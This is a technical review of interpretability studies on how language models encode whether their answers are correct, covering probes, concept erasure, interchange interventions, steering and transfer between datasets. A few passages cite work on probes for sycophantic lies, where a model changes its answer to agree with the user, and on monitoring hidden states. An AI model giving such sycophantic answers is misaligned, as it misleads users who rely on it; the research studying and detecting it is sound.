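The regressions also leave about 85 percent of the fluctuations unexplained, and because they detect only correlations, they don't prove that V1 drives V2 along these directions. In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) tested influence directly in mice by briefly silencing either V1 or a higher visual area called LM. Silencing either area affected neurons in the other, but which neurons were affected changed within a tenth of a second. A subspace fitted to a longer recording may therefore average over several short-lived ones.

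### Brain activity and movement

*BRAID* (2025) notes, citing earlier experiments, that most of the variation in neural activity may be unrelated to the behaviour a researcher is studying. A standard approach first models the neural activity with a small set of hidden variables that change over time, then predicts behaviour from those variables. Like PCA, this approach prioritises whatever varies most in the neural activity.

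In 2021, Omid Sani, Maryam Shanechi and colleagues introduced preferential subspace identification, a method for modelling neural activity that gives priority to the dynamics relevant to behaviour. The method, available in Shanechi Lab's *(I)PSID* software, first extracts variables from past neural activity that help to predict later behaviour. It can then add others to describe the remaining activity.

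The researchers applied the method to two monkeys reaching for and grasping objects. The study's abstract, in Neuroscience News' *Researchers Isolate and Decode Brain Signal Patterns for Specific Behaviors*, reports that the dynamics relevant to behaviour had significantly fewer dimensions than other methods implied. Both counts are again numbers of variables in a model of the same recording. The difference between them shows how much it helps to use behaviour when choosing the variables, as in the proposed comparison between principal components and PLS components for language models. Arm and hand movements involve several quantities at once, so the task itself doesn't force a low count the way a two-class label does.

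*Universal scale-free representations* (2024) examined responses to images in the human visual cortex and found visual information across all the dimensions of the activity, so low dimension counts are not a general property of brain activity. People also shared most of these dimensions once their responses were aligned. The study considered everything the activity reflects about an image, whereas predicting a reach requires only the part of the activity related to the movement.

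## Enough directions, all the directions, and the directions the model uses

Cho and colleagues studied the role of correctness in a model by erasing directions from hidden states, swapping them between hidden states, and pushing hidden states along them. From the swaps they concluded that the causal effect of correctness fits in at most five dimensions. The experiments don't establish this limit, because one direction can be enough to classify, erase or steer a property even when many others carry the same information.

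### One label in a hundred coordinates

Suppose a model writes a label into each of 100 coordinates, as +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. Each coordinate also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. A probe that averages the coordinates cancels most of the noise.

| Coordinates kept | AUC of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.98 |
| 99 | 0.998 |
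| 100 | 0.998 |

The direction that weights all 100 coordinates equally keeps all the hidden state's information about the label, so the smallest sufficient subspace has one dimension. Yet every coordinate carries some information about the label. Deleting any one of them makes no visible difference, and a new probe still predicts the label very well after we delete half.

Deleting the equal mixture, by contrast, removes the label completely. To delete a direction, we subtract each hidden state's component along it, which here means subtracting the average of the 100 coordinates from each coordinate. The label adds the same amount to every coordinate, so the subtraction cancels the label's contribution, and no classifier can recover the label. Deleting the equal mixture in Jiang's two-coordinate example would also leave nothing for a classifier to use.

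We could therefore say that the label takes up 1 direction or 100. We can't infer from either number which directions the model uses, since a later layer might read the average of the coordinates, ten of them, or only the seventh.

### Erasing all linear information

*LEACE* (2023) proves that, after a deletion, no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess if and only if all the class means are equal.

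Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, so classes with equal means get equal average scores. The usual loss functions for training classifiers are convex, so the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Giving every example the same average score therefore does at least as well as using the hidden states. Conversely, if two class means differ, a classifier can reduce its loss by giving a little weight to the difference.

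The means of K classes differ along at most K − 1 directions, so an eraser never has to remove more than that. For two classes, it only has to remove the one direction along which the means differ.

The paper's method, also called LEACE, does this while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

erased state = x − b × [β · (x − μ)] ÷ (β · b)

Here x is the hidden state, μ is the overall mean, b lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and β is the least-squares probe. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. LEACE uses β to estimate how much the label contributes to a hidden state, then subtracts that amount along b, the direction between the class means.

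In the ten-dimensional example from the section on PLS, the classes differ equally in the first two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, but x₁ is much noisier. Ordinary deletion of the direction between the class means turns these coordinates into 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and −0.5(x₁ − x₂). LEACE turns them into 0.9(x₁ − x₂) and −0.1(x₁ − x₂). Both results depend only on x₁ − x₂, which has the same average in both classes. But the average squared change is 7.0 for ordinary deletion and 3.8 for LEACE, which preserves more of the variation in x₁. LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that it moves points at a slant to the plane on which they land, instead of at right angles.

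The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The nested clouds already have equal means, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, and a classifier that measures distance from the centre would still have an AUC of 0.999. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can have an AUC above 0.5 when the class means are equal. Suppose every correct answer scores 0, while three in four incorrect answers score −1 and the rest score 3. Both classes average 0, but the correct answer scores higher in 75 percent of pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

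### Why one direction can succeed where 32 fail

Cho and colleagues tried two older erasure methods on five models. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. For a two-class label, each round deletes one direction.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced the other method, RLACE. It sets up a contest in which an eraser chooses a direction to delete and a linear classifier tries to predict the label from what remains. In the notation of *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), the contest is

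min over θ, max over P, of the total loss on θ · Px

where P deletes the direction and θ is the classifier's list of weights. In experiments with gender, deleting a single direction was enough.

The two methods seem to disagree about correctness.

| Model | AUC before erasure | After RLACE (one direction) | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
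| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

RLACE can remove information about correctness with one deletion, while INLP needs more than 32, because the two methods delete different directions. RLACE looks for the direction whose removal hurts a classifier most, which for two classes is the direction between the means. INLP deletes the direction that a probe happens to use, so its results don't necessarily mean that the models store correctness in more than 32 separate places.

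A good probe gives less weight to noisy coordinates, so its direction usually differs from the direction between the class means. After we delete the best probe's direction in the ten-dimensional example, the means still differ, and a new probe reaches an AUC of 0.66, down from 0.93. Deleting the direction between the means would have reduced the AUC to 0.5 in one step.

INLP is even slower when labels are scarce. For the shifted clouds with 100 examples per class, the estimated direction between the means was 66 degrees from the true one, so deleting it lowers the best possible AUC only from 0.92 to 0.90. The same problem occurs with real probes. On GPT-2, the first round of INLP lowered the AUC on the training examples only from 1.00 to 0.94, which was the largest drop of any round.

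*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) made a similar comparison on word vectors. Removing the one direction between the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the vectors less, changing fewer of their nearest neighbors.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one direction is enough in theory for any two-class label, so the RLACE result can't distinguish one dimension from eight. But their conclusion that the subspace they found is "not a redundant correlate" doesn't follow. In the 100-coordinate example, RLACE would also bring the AUC to 0.5 with one deletion, even though the label is as redundant as possible.

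The drop to chance may also overstate how much RLACE removed. Once an eraser makes the class means of its training examples equal, a new linear probe trained on the same examples has nothing to learn from. The true class means may still differ, and a probe trained on newly labeled examples might detect the difference.

### What two coordinates leave behind

We can find out whether information exists outside a small subspace by removing what the subspace predicts and testing the remainder. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, using a network trained on the histories of people using a tutoring platform. They summarised the network's hidden state with two coordinates. One describes whether a learner's recent answers were better or worse than expected, and the other describes how well the learner's activity matches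 the topics they struggle with.

The two coordinates alone kept 91.7 percent of the full hidden state's score on the study's response task. When the researchers subtracted everything the two coordinates could predict about the hidden state, the remainder still kept 91.5 percent. The task information was therefore not confined to those two dimensions, although the first result alone might have suggested that it was.

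The same thing would happen in the 100-coordinate example. The first coordinate predicts the others poorly because its noise is independent of theirs, so subtracting its predictions leaves about 96 percent of the label's contribution to each of the other coordinates.

The percentages may overstate how informative both parts are, because guessing often earns part of a score. The remainder was also less complete by other measures. It kept 80.2 percent of the score for how learners' states change from one step to the next, and 59.7 percent of a broader score for the overall pattern of those states. The two coordinates kept 90.8 percent of the broader score.

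### Erasing a property from a running model

Cho and colleagues' erasure tests measured only whether a probe could still detect correctness. To test whether a model uses a property, we have to erase it while the model is running and see what changes in the output.

The experiments in *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. With 18 tags, such as "noun" and "verb", LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, almost half of the hidden state, and a probe could still predict the tags afterward better than by always choosing the most common one.

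The two methods also had their greatest effects at different layers. LEACE had little effect on BERT's predictions of missing words until layer 8, and its effect was greatest at layer 11. INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6, but deleting 360 dimensions would probably damage much besides part-of-speech information. Probes for part of speech work best in layers earlier than layer 11.

In a second experiment, the researchers erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. They worked from the first layer to the last because each deletion changes the hidden states that later layers receive. The table shows the prediction loss of LLaMA-7B, where lower is better.

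| Intervention | Loss (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Deleting the same number of random dimensions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| An older eraser, SAL | 3.24 |
| Predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 |

The random-deletion control shows that losing a few dimensions does little harm in itself. LEACE and SAL both remove everything a linear classifier could learn about the tags, but SAL does not account for correlations between coordinates. SAL did so much damage that the model predicted worse than it would have without using the context. An estimate of how much a model relies on a property therefore depends on the eraser. Even the smaller increase under LEACE may partly reflect damage to other information that varies with part of speech.

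### Swapping directions between hidden states

An interchange intervention replaces, rather than deletes, part of a model's hidden state. The researcher runs the model on one input, swaps in the corresponding part from another input, and lets the model continue. If the output changes as though the first input had the second input's value for some property, the swapped part may carry that property.

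The swapped part can be a state's position along a direction. For example, the hidden states (4, 1) and (0, 3) lie 3.2 and 2.4 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). To give the first state the second's position, we move it back 0.8 units along that direction, to (3.52, 0.36), which leaves its component at right angles to the direction unchanged.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. It starts with k random directions and adjusts them so that the swaps change the output in the intended way as strongly or as often as possible. Repeating the search with different values of k should show how many directions the property needs.

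Cho and colleagues ran such a sweep with values of k from 1 to 32.

| Model | AUC with 1 direction | Best AUC | AUC with 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 at 5 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 at 1 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 at 2 and 3 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 at 3 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 at 3 | 0.894 |

The paper bases its limit of five directions on the peaks, which lie between 1 and 5. But the best setting scores at most 0.011 higher than a single direction, so the sweep gives little reason to prefer five directions to one.

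Cho and colleagues applied DAS to stored hidden states and trained it to flip a classifier's prediction, not the language models' own answers. They never passed a swapped state through the models' later layers. The AUC measures how well the classifier separates correct answers from incorrect ones, not how often a swap succeeds.

If the classifier is linear, the low count is also unsurprising. Swapping two hidden states' positions along the classifier's weight vector always swaps their scores, so one direction is enough no matter how the model represents correctness. The sweep therefore does not measure causal rank, the number of directions one must change to alter the model's behavior. To measure that, the researchers would have to pass the swapped states through the remaining layers and record the model's answers for each value of k.

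### Pushing along one direction

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's hidden states while the model writes its answer. Cho and colleagues learned a direction for correctness from 200 TruthfulQA questions and then steered the model on the other 617. At the strongest setting, the added vector was a quarter as long as a typical hidden state.

Qwen2-7B's error rate was 56 percent without steering. It rose to 61 percent when the researchers steered towards "incorrect" and fell to 52 percent when they steered towards "correct". The table gives the difference between the two extremes for six models, in percentage points. As controls, the researchers steered along a random direction, and along the part of that random direction at right angles to the learned one.

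| Model | Learned direction | Random | Right-angle control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction reduced errors in every model, and in three by 9 points or more. The evidence is weaker for Gemma-2-2B, where both controls had larger effects than the learned direction, but with the opposite sign. With 617 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.8 points if we treat the two extremes as independent samples. It should be somewhat smaller because both use the same questions.

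The two controls are also nearly the same. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is already almost at right angles to the learned one, so removing their small overlap barely changes it. A direction learned for another label, such as whether an answer contains a negation, would be a stricter comparison. This is especially relevant because the automatic judge scored answers by counting the words they shared with lists of correct and incorrect ones, so a push that changed the model's style could have changed its score.

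Steering thus gives good evidence, at least in the Qwen models and the smallest Llama, that moving hidden states along one direction at one layer affects the answers. As Cho and colleagues point out, it gives no evidence about how many dimensions the model uses. In the 100-coordinate example, a push along the equal mixture changes all the copies at once, so it would work whether the model used one copy or all of them.

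*MidSteer* (2026) connects steering with erasure. A researcher can subtract each hidden state's component along the steering direction instead of adding a fixed vector. If the data are centred and have equal variance in every direction, this subtraction is identical to LEACE.

A strong push can also produce hidden states that the model would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that both DAS and simple changes along the difference between class means moved hidden states away from their natural distribution, even when the model's behaviour changed as intended.

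### Effects through dormant pathways

An intervention can change a model's output through a direction that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input, x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. Only the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first also varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed but is always 0.

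Suppose the input is 1, and we swap in part of the hidden state for an input of 5. Swapping the third coordinate changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the equal mixture of the first two coordinates also changes the output to 5, because it moves the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the dormant second coordinate.

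Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. They gave the model unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They swapped hidden values between versions with the two names in a different order, to try to make the model choose "John". The first measure below is the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name.

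| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 units in one feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping one direction within it greatly weakened the right answer. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. They concluded that the swap had activated a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, and they had independent reasons to trust it from earlier work on how GPT-2 solves this task.

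Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden states naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that truly carries a property will often include an ignored part. They apply the test to the third coordinate of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. Removing its ignored part reduces the effect of the swap by 80 percent, so the coordinate would fail the test.

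In this calculation, removing the ignored part shortens the direction. If we instead restore the direction to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the third coordinate keeps its full effect. The mixture of the first two coordinates does too, because the tiny network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the real pathway from the dormant one in this example. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer affects later layers along up to 768 directions.

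Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping only 4.2 percent of predictions means the search found no relevant structure in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the final choice.

Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that calling one pathway real and another dormant is arbitrary in the tiny network, because rotating the network's coordinates can swap the two. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The feed-forward layer may also contain two active pathways that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in a great many layers.

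Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to judge these cases without settling which pathway is real. They compare every learned swap with a swap of the whole hidden state, which involves no learning. For small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

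Suppose two inputs produce hidden states that differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because the swap also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If the output were the second coordinate alone, swapping the whole state would have no effect, but swapping along the equal mixture of the two coordinates would still change the output by 0.5, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

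DAS tends to find such directions when its training rewards larger effects without limit. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction in the last hidden state moved the output three times as far as the whole state did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess at the last hidden state by training DAS to match the whole state's effect. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trusted has some excess by this standard, with an effect of 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent for the whole state.

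The same theory explains why one direction can be enough to control an output. If we record only how much higher a model scores one answer than another, and the final step computes that difference along the same direction for every input, then swapping along that direction has about the same effect as swapping the whole last hidden state. The measured causal rank would be 1, just as a two-class probe always has a readout dimension of 1. A higher rank can be found only with inputs or outputs that depend on different directions. For example, a model might use one coordinate for the correctness of medical answers and another for the correctness of legal answers. An experiment on either subject alone would give a causal rank of 1, while an experiment on both would give 2.

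## Where in the hidden states the label's directions lie

Even if a probe needs only three directions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, those directions may have too little variance for PCA to find, may change from layer to layer, or may work on only one dataset. A low count therefore doesn't establish that correctness has a fixed place in the hidden state that engineers could locate once and then monitor.

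### Variance and relevance

As with the shifted clouds, a label can be easy to predict and still add little to the variance. If two equally common classes have means d apart, the label adds d²/4 to the variance along the line between them, so PCA ranks that direction near the top only if little else in the dataset varies much.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) studies Llama-3.1-8B on sentences about which country a city is in, all built on the same template. Truth is one of the few things that vary among these sentences, and by layer 14 the first two principal components separate true ones from false ones almost perfectly. The first two components do not separate true from false open-domain claims. The paper attributes this to differences in vocabulary and grammar, which dominate the variance of longer sentences.

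Sometimes a single principal component accounts for most of the variance in a model's hidden states. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 65,705 hidden states from the small open model Pythia-160M. In layers 3 to 7, the first component accounted for 91 to 93 percent of the variance, compared with 4 to 5 percent in untrained copies of the model. With a 90 percent cut-off, the linear span dimension of these layers would be 1. After the model's final normalisation, which rescales each hidden state, the first component accounted for 6 percent.

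High-variance directions can still matter to the model. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case study in which deleting the top component at layer 12 changed the format of a model's reply so that it gave the answer directly.

Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, measured how many high-variance directions a correctness probe needs. They had Gemma-2-2b-it answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word was right. They then repeated the training with only the k leading directions from a singular value decomposition, which is equivalent to PCA when the data are centred. The table shows the AUC on three datasets after training on TriviaQA alone.

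| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | No better than chance |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | No better than chance |

In Cho and colleagues' sweep, a Gemma model of the same size did best with 3 PLS components. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Bhandari and colleagues' label depends on both the answer and the added word. If the model encoded these two facts on separate axes, the four combinations would lie at the corners of a square, with matching pairs at opposite corners, and no linear probe could beat chance. The best linear probe had an AUC of 0.71, so the model must represent part of the match itself. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural network may compute the rest.

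The probe needed far more directions for PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, than for TriviaQA. Someone who had tested only on TriviaQA might have kept 32 directions and lost most of the signal that carries over to rare subjects.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that the high-variance directions were enough for a class-mean probe, which had almost the same AUC on the first 64 principal components as on the full hidden state. The paper uses this result to justify dropping the later components for other linear probes too, since each accounts for well under 1 percent of the variance.

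That step can fail because class-mean probes are a special case. Along a direction with variance v, the means of two equally common classes can be at most 2√v apart. A class-mean probe weights each direction by the distance between the means, so it gives little weight to a low-variance direction, even one that separates the classes cleanly. A probe that corrects for noise can give the same direction a large weight, as PLS did for the quieter coordinate in the ten-dimensional example.

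#### Equal importance, unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether features that matter equally to a network's task also account for equal variance in its hidden states. They trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

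The networks learned to identify both features perfectly on new examples. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report in *Representation biases* (2025) that the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5 percent. With only the top two principal components, a network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. Pushing the hidden states along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature and, unless the push was extremely large, did not change its answer for the other.

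The imbalance had two main causes. Networks learned the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one first reduced the imbalance. The hard feature can also be computed in several ways, so its variance can be split among different patterns. When the researchers accounted for both the training order and all of these patterns, the imbalance disappeared.

Rare features also took up less variance than common ones, partly because a feature that shifts the hidden state by a distance d in a share p of examples adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. This is 0.25d² for a feature present half the time, but about 0.01d² for a mistake that a model makes once in a hundred answers. PCA on ordinary traffic could easily miss such a mistake, even if it shifts the hidden state a long way.

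The bias towards easy features is not universal. In one experiment, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour in the representations of ResNet image classifiers, although the networks learned colour more easily. All these networks are also much simpler than language models. Experiments on them show that a feature's share of the variance can differ from its importance, but not how much the two differ in a model like Qwen2-7B.

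### Which layer to use

Cho and colleagues varied the layer and the number of PLS components together in one model. They don't name the model, but the results fit Mistral-7B. With five components, the AUC was 0.52 at the first layer and 0.92 at layer 23. At layer 23, one component gave 0.86, so the other four added only 0.06.

They conclude that the choice of layer matters 11 times as much as the number of components, based on relative gains of 77 and 7 percent. The absolute gains in AUC are 0.40 and 0.06, a ratio of about 7. Both ratios depend on including the first layer, where the last token's state has had little chance to combine the answer with the question. The later layers differ much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.59 at the first layer, 0.92 at layer 16 and 0.87 at the last. Using the last layer instead of the best one would lower that model's AUC by about 0.05, while using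 32 components instead of 2 lowers it by 0.04.

The best layer was the last one in all three GPT-2 models, and 46 to 75 percent of the way through the eight larger models. Among those eight, the best layer does not come consistently earlier in larger models, although Cho and colleagues say that it moves earlier as models grow. It came earliest in Llama-3.2-3B, and in the Qwen family it was at 61 percent of the depth for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 75 percent for 7 billion and 69 percent for 14 billion. Size may not explain the difference between the GPT-2 models and the larger ones, because the GPT-2 models are also older and have no instruction training.

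Other recent studies found that middle layers work well. Bhandari and colleagues' neural-network probes worked best about halfway through each of three models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B because probes there transferred best between kinds of truth.

The best depth also depends on the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified simple factual statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32. Probes became accurate only in much later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Judging these statements requires intermediate results, which the model probably needs more layers to compute.

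The number of prominent directions changes with depth. Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions at layer 12, one that works for all statements (G) and one that reverses when a statement contains "not" (P). *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured both across the layers of the same Llama-3.1 model. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and by the middle layers G was dominant. Had Bürger and colleagues looked at a different layer, they might have seen only one main truth direction.

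AUC peaks at the layer where a label is easiest to predict, but the model may add or use that information at a different layer, because signals can stay in the residual stream for many layers. A signal's direction can also change between layers. In Cho and colleagues' models, the average similarity between probes at different layers was 0.81 within the last 30 percent of the depth and 0.58 within the middle 40 percent, where 1 means the same direction. Cho and colleagues describe correctness as linearly available only in the last 30 percent, but in six of the eight larger models the best layer comes earlier.

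### From one dataset to another

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They also tried joint training, in which a probe is trained on several datasets and tested on another. The table gives the average AUC on the three test datasets. For comparison, the last column averages the paper's results for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Those probes used eight PLS components instead of five.

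| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Joint training | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The first column is less reliable than the others. The standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.20 for transfer in Mistral-7B, and a separate table in the paper implies 0.65 for Qwen2-1.5B instead of 0.53. Even so, it is clear that probes trained on TruthfulQA alone transfer poorly, and that joint training recovers much of the loss in the five instruction-tuned models but barely helps the GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues point out that all their models under a billion parameters lack instruction training,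 so they can't tell whether size or training is responsible for the difference.

On HaluEval, a fifth dataset, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47, which means they tended to score incorrect answers above correct ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98 or 0.99. Cho and colleagues report that the two datasets' directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08.

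#### What the angle between two probes means

If the hidden states varied equally in all directions, a probe at right angles to the correct one would have an AUC of about 0.5, so the right angle alone doesn't explain an AUC of 0.18. But the states vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make the scores of perpendicular probes correlated. Suppose two independent coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are at right angles, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.8 because both depend mostly on the first coordinate. Reversing the signs of the second probe's weights would make the correlation −0.8.

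Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes with a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data, which equals the correlation between the probes' scores. In their experiments, this weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine.

Ying and colleagues leave the reason for this close fit to future work, but the algebra of least squares explains much of it. The least-squares probe β for the test dataset satisfies Sβ = b, where S is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and b lists their covariances with the label. Substituting this into the weighted cosine gives the correlation between the other probe's scores and the test labels, multiplied by a constant for that dataset, so the weighted cosine is itself a measure of transfer. They used logistic regression, which often gives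 a direction similar to the least-squares one.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues also used the plain cosine. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to seven datasets and called most pairs of directions nearly orthogonal because their cosines were below 0.5. But two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.3 or 0.4 would be a substantial similarity.

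Azizian and colleagues' transfer results don't depend on the cosine. Their probes transferred between datasets of general factual questions, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but usually failed between those and biology or mathematics. Neither training on the other six datasets nor searching for the best combination of those datasets' probe directions solved the problem. By contrast, Cho and colleagues succeeded with joint training, possibly because they used only factual and everyday questions, while Azizian and colleagues included mathematics problems. Another possible reason is that Cho and colleagues used supplied answers.

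#### Small subspaces that don't coincide

The count on each dataset can still be low. In the earlier example of ten subjects with perpendicular directions, a sweep on any one subject could give a count of one, although the subjects together need ten directions.

Joint training on ten subjects can succeed even if each subject has its own unrelated direction, because a mixture of all ten works to some extent on every subject. Success on a dataset left out of training is stronger evidence of a shared direction, since a mixture of unrelated directions wouldn't help with a new subject. By this standard, Cho and colleagues have good evidence that their datasets partly share a direction in the larger models.

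Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional, worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all five kinds and sycophantic lies together worked well on all of them. After the researchers removed the general directions they had found, new probes could still classify one kind of statement well but did little better than chance on the rest.

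The arrangement also changes during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it. So a direction found in one version of a model may work less well in the next.

#### Different directions or different cues

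A simpler possible explanation for poor transfer is that probes learn cues specific to each dataset. HaluEval looks like a strong example. Probes on even the smallest GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.98 there, but only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. Something about how HaluEval's incorrect answers are written probably gives them away, since GPT-2 is unlikely to have learned the answers to that dataset so much better.

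Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that HaluEval's supplied answers caused the below-chance scores. They used HaluEval's questions but had the models write their own answers, and probes trained on TriviaQA reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on those answers. The comparison isn't clean, because their training data and probes also differed from Cho and colleagues'.

Bhandari and colleagues also tried to remove such cues directly. In their design, the right word follows equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so an answer's length or style can't reveal the label. The table compares this design with ordinary training on "correct" and "incorrect", for neural-network probes on Gemma-2-2b-it.

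| Test dataset | Ordinary labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same as training) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Across three models and two new datasets, probes trained on balanced labels did better than ordinary probes in five of six cases, as we would expect if ordinary probes depend partly on cues that hold only in the training data. But the two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different tokens, one at the end of the answer and the other at the added word, and this could account for some of the difference.

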